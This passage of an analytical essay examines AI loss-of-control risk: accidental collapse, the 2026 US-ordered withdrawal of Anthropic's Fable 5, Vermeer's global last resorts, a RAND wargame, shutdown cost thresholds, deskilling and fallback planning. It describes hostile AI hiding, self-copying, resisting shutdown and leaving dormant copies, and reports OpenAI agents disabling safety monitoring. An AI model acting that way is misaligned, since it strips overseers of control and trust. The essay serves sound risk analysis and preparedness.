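However, the scenario isn't a pure accident, because it depends on an orchestrated attack on three continents. The attackers could be people using AI rather than a hostile AI. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

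Her reply is convincing about how fast and how far a crisis could spread, but much less so about whether it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Connections also help people recover, as when France and Morocco supplied electricity to Spain. War is a better reason to fear a permanent crisis, since governments fighting each other may destroy equipment faster than anyone can replace it.

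### Malfunctions in a well-aligned AI

Stix and colleagues expect even well-aligned AI to malfunction occasionally, and they argue that these malfunctions could cause loss of control. They think companies and governments will keep giving AI more access and more important work until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or can get, everything it needs to cause loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", meaning a malfunction without misalignment.

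Stix and colleagues compare a state of vulnerability to a bomb that needs only a spark. Nobody can prove that a system will never malfunction, so they think society should assume that such a state would eventually lead to loss of control.

If a malfunction that would cause loss of control had a 1% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This assumes that the risk stays constant, but people usually learn from accidents. After a faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024, for instance, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages.

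A more basic problem is that Stix and colleagues assume what they need to show, that a malfunction alone would be enough to cause loss of control. They define a state of vulnerability as one in which a trigger is enough, and they count pure malfunctions as triggers. Their only example of a pure malfunction is a bug in GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI, which came nowhere near causing loss of control of anything important. When users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the model explained the word "distribute".

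An AI with a hostile goal might hide, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. A random fault is unlikely to do all three, because each takes a series of coordinated steps. The access and abilities that would make a misaligned AI unstoppable might therefore be harmless in an AI that broke down.

The argument is much stronger for what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, in which the damage is severe but people can still contain it at great cost. A malfunctioning AI that ran a national grid or a payment system could plausibly cause that, although people could often disconnect it and would then face a long and expensive repair.

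Malfunctions are most likely to persist when the faulty program can copy itself. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to spread quietly across the early internet. It was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy, but he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until thousands of computers became extremely slow. Administrators removed the program within days, but a faulty AI agent that could copy itself and find new ways into computers might be much harder to remove.

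### Whether a breakdown would last

A collapse would tend to stop the AI that caused it. If a malfunctioning system brought down the grid, it would probably shut down too once its backup generators ran out of fuel. This would limit how long the AI could do damage, but would not undo the damage already done. Hospitals and water pumps would also be affected, because they need the same grid. This protection weakens as AI companies build their own power stations, because an AI might then keep running while nearby towns had no electricity.

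People would also start repairs straight away. In Portugal, engineers kept trying until their two power stations started, and after the CrowdStrike outage technicians restarted computers one by one. If a disaster left only 1% of a grid working, and engineers could use the working part to double its size every ten days, the whole grid would be running again in about 66 days. Many people could die during such a long blackout, but even a small surviving part of the grid might be enough for a full recovery.

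Neither case is a good test of a worldwide collapse. Spain had neighbours with working grids, and CrowdStrike's customers had electricity, telephones and many computers that the update had not reached. The Iberian blackout was also easier to reverse because safety devices disconnected the generators before the high voltage could damage them. These disconnections spread the blackout, but they helped make a 16-hour recovery possible.

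For a breakdown to become permanent, something would have to stop people from repairing systems faster than they failed. Several things could do this:

- The failures might destroy equipment that takes years to replace. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive even when factories are working normally.
- The cause might remain active, like a self-copying program that breaks each system again soon after engineers repair it.
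- There might be no unaffected region to send electricity, food or spare parts.
- The people making repairs might depend on the AI that had failed, or might have forgotten how to do the work without it.
- War or hunger might kill or scatter the people who could make the repairs.

One of these problems alone would probably not be enough. For example, a region whose transformers were destroyed could still import new ones if the rest of the world was working. An accident would have to cause several of these problems at once across most of the world, which seems much less likely than even a very large blackout. The RAND team's view is that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That view does not cover a permanent collapse that some people survive, but many of the same obstacles would apply.

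Accidents could contribute to a lasting loss of control less directly, through how people respond to them. Spanish operators could not switch their equipment fast enough by hand, so an obvious remedy is to automate more of the switching. ENTSO-E recommends updating the grid's automatic defences to handle fast voltage changes, which is sensible and doesn't require AI. But if people responded to every accident by giving machines more of the work, they could end up with systems that rarely failed and that nobody knew how to run without AI.

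## Whether a society that depends on AI could switch it off

People own the switches and can physically cut the power to AI, which is a common reply to worries about losing control of it. How far the AI has spread determines who would have to act and what else would stop along with it. A few companies can turn off a single model within hours, but nobody has a reliable way to turn off an AI that has copied itself across the world's networks. Between these extremes, the main obstacle is often that a society would lose the work it has handed to AI.

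### Stopping one model

A commercial model usually runs in data centres that belong to its developer or to cloud companies. Without cutting the power, the developer can stop answering requests, and each cloud company can remove the model from its service.

The US government forced a withdrawal of this kind in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that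 it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The British broadcaster LBC reported that Anthropic also had to ask Amazon's cloud unit to remove the models for all users in all regions, which Amazon confirmed late the same day.

The companies acted quickly, but their only means of switching off the models was imprecise and did not reach every copy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to a preview version of Mythos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off. The episode was also an easy test, because neither the company nor the models resisted.

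### What users lost in June 2026

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Security specialists complained most loudly. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 of them argued that the order had taken the best tools from the people protecting networks. But defenders still had good tools. When Anthropic tested weaker models, many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Opus 4.8 had stayed online throughout. Most businesses probably lost little. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the business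 research firm Forrester, points out that the models were only days old and few companies had built them into anything important.

Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, give some idea of how users replaced Fable 5. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's share of the text people sent through the service fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last week of June. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, reached 6.7% in the same period. Daily figures in the analysis show that people were already using an older version of GLM. The combined share of the two versions rose from just under 2% to about 7%, although the analysis describes GLM as rising from zero.

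The withdrawal was probably only part of the reason. GLM-5.2 was new and cost a tenth as much as Fable 5, so it would have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's total traffic on OpenRouter fell by only about 5%, which suggests that many of its customers kept using its older models. Some developers finished small projects with GLM-5.2 and noticed nothing wrong, while others complained that its reasoning repeated itself without making progress. Switching is also harder for most organisations than for OpenRouter's customers, who chose a service designed for it. A hospital that had trained its staff and adjusted its software around one model would need much longer.

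Some users ended up with GLM-5.2, which is harder to stop because Z.ai published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and run it, and Z.ai could not withdraw those copies even if the Chinese government ordered it to.

### Stopping one company's systems

Stopping everything that a large AI company runs would be harder, though still possible. The company's staff could shut down its servers, cloud companies could close its accounts, and data-centre owners could cut the electricity. A government could order any of them to act. They would need to know where every copy of the AI was running and stop them all at about the same time, since one remaining copy might restart the others. Anyone disconnecting a data centre from the grid would also have to stop its backup generators, which start automatically.

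The company might also have its own AI agents managing the servers. OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitoring in October while doing routine work, so staff might not be able to trust what such agents reported during a shutdown.

In June 2026, customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models. But if the whole company shut down, they would all have to switch to its rivals at once, and the rivals might not have enough spare chips.

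Gruetzemacher proposes matching the response to the danger. The mildest steps are closer monitoring and isolating the affected system. The next are dividing or shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. The last is turning off power supplies and factories, accepting catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse. People would take these steps deliberately against a hostile AI, which can adapt to each one. For accidents, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

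Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI from getting rid of it. A hostile AI might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again as soon as people restored the network. People would have to keep the affected systems off until they had found the copies, which could take much longer than the shutdown and do far more economic damage.

### Stopping AI that has spread across the world

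If an AI had spread to computers in many countries, nobody would have a single switch that could turn them all off. Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts for this situation in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

The most destructive option for switching off an AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics and power grids. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, so nobody can be sure how many data centres would stop working. The attack would probably also wreck the power and communications that people needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear states might mistake it for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that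 it may not be viable.

The second is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI could not spread or coordinate. The internet has few central points of failure, so this would take simultaneous action by many organisations in several countries. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic might work for a while, but a capable AI could perhaps get around this. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting the whole internet in time would be impossible. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to hunt it down without the internet, while banks, emergency services and power companies struggled to operate.

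The third is to release specialised AI programs against it. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needed. Another would find copies of the AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these programs more likely to work than the other two measures, but they are still highly speculative. They might also get out of control, and restrictions meant to prevent this could leave them too weak to defeat the hostile AI. Their main advantage is that people could give them whole data centres to run on, whereas the hostile AI might have only the computers it could break into.

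Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important, and that governments should plan together in advance. His argument is persuasive for that case, but he deliberately left out local measures. Where people know which sites to target, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. His conclusions therefore do not show that people could not stop a single company's systems.

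He also assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers, which no current AI can do. The most capable models also need powerful chips, which limits where they can run undetected. People could in principle inspect and wipe the suitable machines one by one, and the AI's dependence on people would give them time to do it. But letting the grid fail to cut off the AI's power would harm people too, possibly before it stopped the AI.

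### Deciding what to switch off

People might also disagree about what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Participants played senior US officials advising the president. They learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

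The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for fighting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Preparing to fight a country makes it very hard to cooperate with it, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response a week later.

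Some measures seemed sensible whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But in every run, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of computer-controlled vehicles, robots and other machines. They did not know which systems were most at risk or exactly how to turn them off. Private companies, some abroad, make and run many of these machines, and the government had no ready way to coordinate with those companies. Some players wanted physical off switches, since an attacker could disable a switch that relied on software. In two runs, players also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

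The exercise is better evidence about gaps in planning than about how a real government would behave. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. Still, if people who work on these problems professionally could not say what to unplug, a real cabinet would probably struggle too.

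### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Even a government that knew how to switch an AI off would have to decide whether the danger justified it. A simple rule is to shut the AI down when

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that people have lost control, L is the loss they would suffer by waiting if they had, and C is the harm of doing without the AI. Suppose L is 1,000. If C is 10, people should withdraw the AI once p is above 1%. If they have come to rely on it so much that C is 200, they should wait until p is above 20%.

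A shutdown might also fail. If it has only a 50% chance of preventing the loss, people need to be twice as confident that something is wrong before a shutdown is worth trying.

| Cost of withdrawal (L = 1,000) | Required p if the shutdown is sure to work | Required p if it has a 50% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 200 | 20% | 40% |
| 600 | 60% | never worth it |

Vermeer's last resorts would do great harm and might well fail, so they could make sense only if L were enormous, as it would be if humanity's survival were at stake.

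Reliance can therefore protect an AI even if the AI does nothing to protect itself. Suppose the evidence suggests a 5% chance that people have lost control, and waiting has an expected loss of 50. If withdrawal would mean a loss of 10, they switch the AI off. If it would mean a loss of 200, they are right to wait. Their dependence has then raised their expected loss by 40, even though everyone made a reasonable decision. If such an alarm came once every 20 years on average, it would be worth spending up to 2 a year to keep the loss from withdrawal at 10.

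In a real crisis nobody would know p or L precisely, and people could also wait a day for better evidence or turn off only part of a system. The rule also assumes that whoever decides bears all the costs. A company that would pay the whole cost of a shutdown but suffer only a tenth of the loss from waiting would need ten times as much evidence before acting. That is a good reason to let governments order shutdowns. But governments can also act on weak evidence. Anthropic argued that the US government did so in June, when the order gave no details of the security concern.

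A low threshold also means many false alarms. If people shut down an AI whenever p was just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary. That could still be the right policy, but it would be hard to defend to the public after the third or fourth false alarm.

### Losing the skill to take over

Switching off AI becomes harder as people forget how to do the work it took over. In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate what they can, then leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong. Operators also have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than running it normally, but automation has removed the practice that would keep them skilled. Bainbridge noted that the first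 operators of automated plants still used what they had learned by running plants by hand, experience that later operators would not have.

Some skills last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a computer display. People who can still work the controls may therefore overestimate how well they could take over from an automated system.

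A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that skills can decline within months. It covered four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying. But this was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall.

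People who learn a job with AI may never acquire its skills. In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly faster, and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. People who asked the assistant to explain things generally learned more than those who let it write the code.

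These studies are small and cover very different jobs, so they can't show how quickly a whole society would lose its skills. But they suggest that C can rise even when a company's use of AI stays the same, because the employees who remember the old way of working retire and their replacements have never worked that way.

### Keeping withdrawal affordable

Manual fallback can work well when people still have the skills and equipment for it. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. When a cyberattack locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants switched to manual work, and retired employees came back to show colleagues how to do it. The attack still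 cost the company tens of millions of dollars, and would presumably have cost more if nobody had remembered the old methods.

Keeping people able to do the work without AI means paying them to do some of it more slowly than a machine could. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run a plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was too risky. She also pointed out that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least real practice. Companies are tempted to spend the least on training for these systems.

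Spare suppliers are cheaper but protect against a narrower problem. Forrester advises companies to list every task that relies on a particular model, build software that can switch between models, and test the alternatives in advance. This takes engineering work because models behave differently. Gartner, another research firm, recommends choosing a substitute for each task and pausing any task that cannot tolerate a weaker one. The experience of June 2026 suggests these preparations work well when a company loses one model. A spare model would be much less useful if it ran in the same data centres, had the same fault, or was also under suspicion.

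Rehearsals show whether a fallback works in practice. The two Portuguese power stations that were supposed to restart the grid in 2025 both failed at their first attempt, a problem much better discovered in a drill. Netflix deliberately switches off parts of its computer systems while its engineers are at work, and once practised losing an entire region of Amazon's cloud. When part of that cloud did fail in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited the exercises. Such tests take staff time and occasionally cause the trouble they are meant to prevent. Nobody has published a comparable test in which a large organisation turned off all its AI for a week.

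Incident plans set out in advance who can order a shutdown and whom they must call. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways of containing their systems and that governments coordinate across industries and borders. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit breakers could be introduced first, since they would meet little political resistance. But they need careful design. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading after steep falls, and abandoned it within days because investors were rushing to sell before the halt.

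Gruetzemacher also recommends protecting food, medicine and power supplies against the shutdown itself, arguing that leaders will authorise a shutdown more readily if they expect the harm to be manageable. These preparations reduce C in the formula. They might also make a hostile AI less confident that people would hesitate, and so less willing to try to take control.

Spending on fallbacks looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Jackson argues that companies and countries that manage AI accidents well could overtake rivals that adopted AI sooner, because long-run success depends on the benefit left after subtracting the damage. That may be true over decades, but a company that has dismissed its last manual operators will have lower costs next year than one that has kept them. Regulators can reduce the pressure to cut these costs by requiring every company in an industry to keep a fallback.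 Since January 2025, for example, European Union law has required banks and insurers to have and test a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports an important part of their business.
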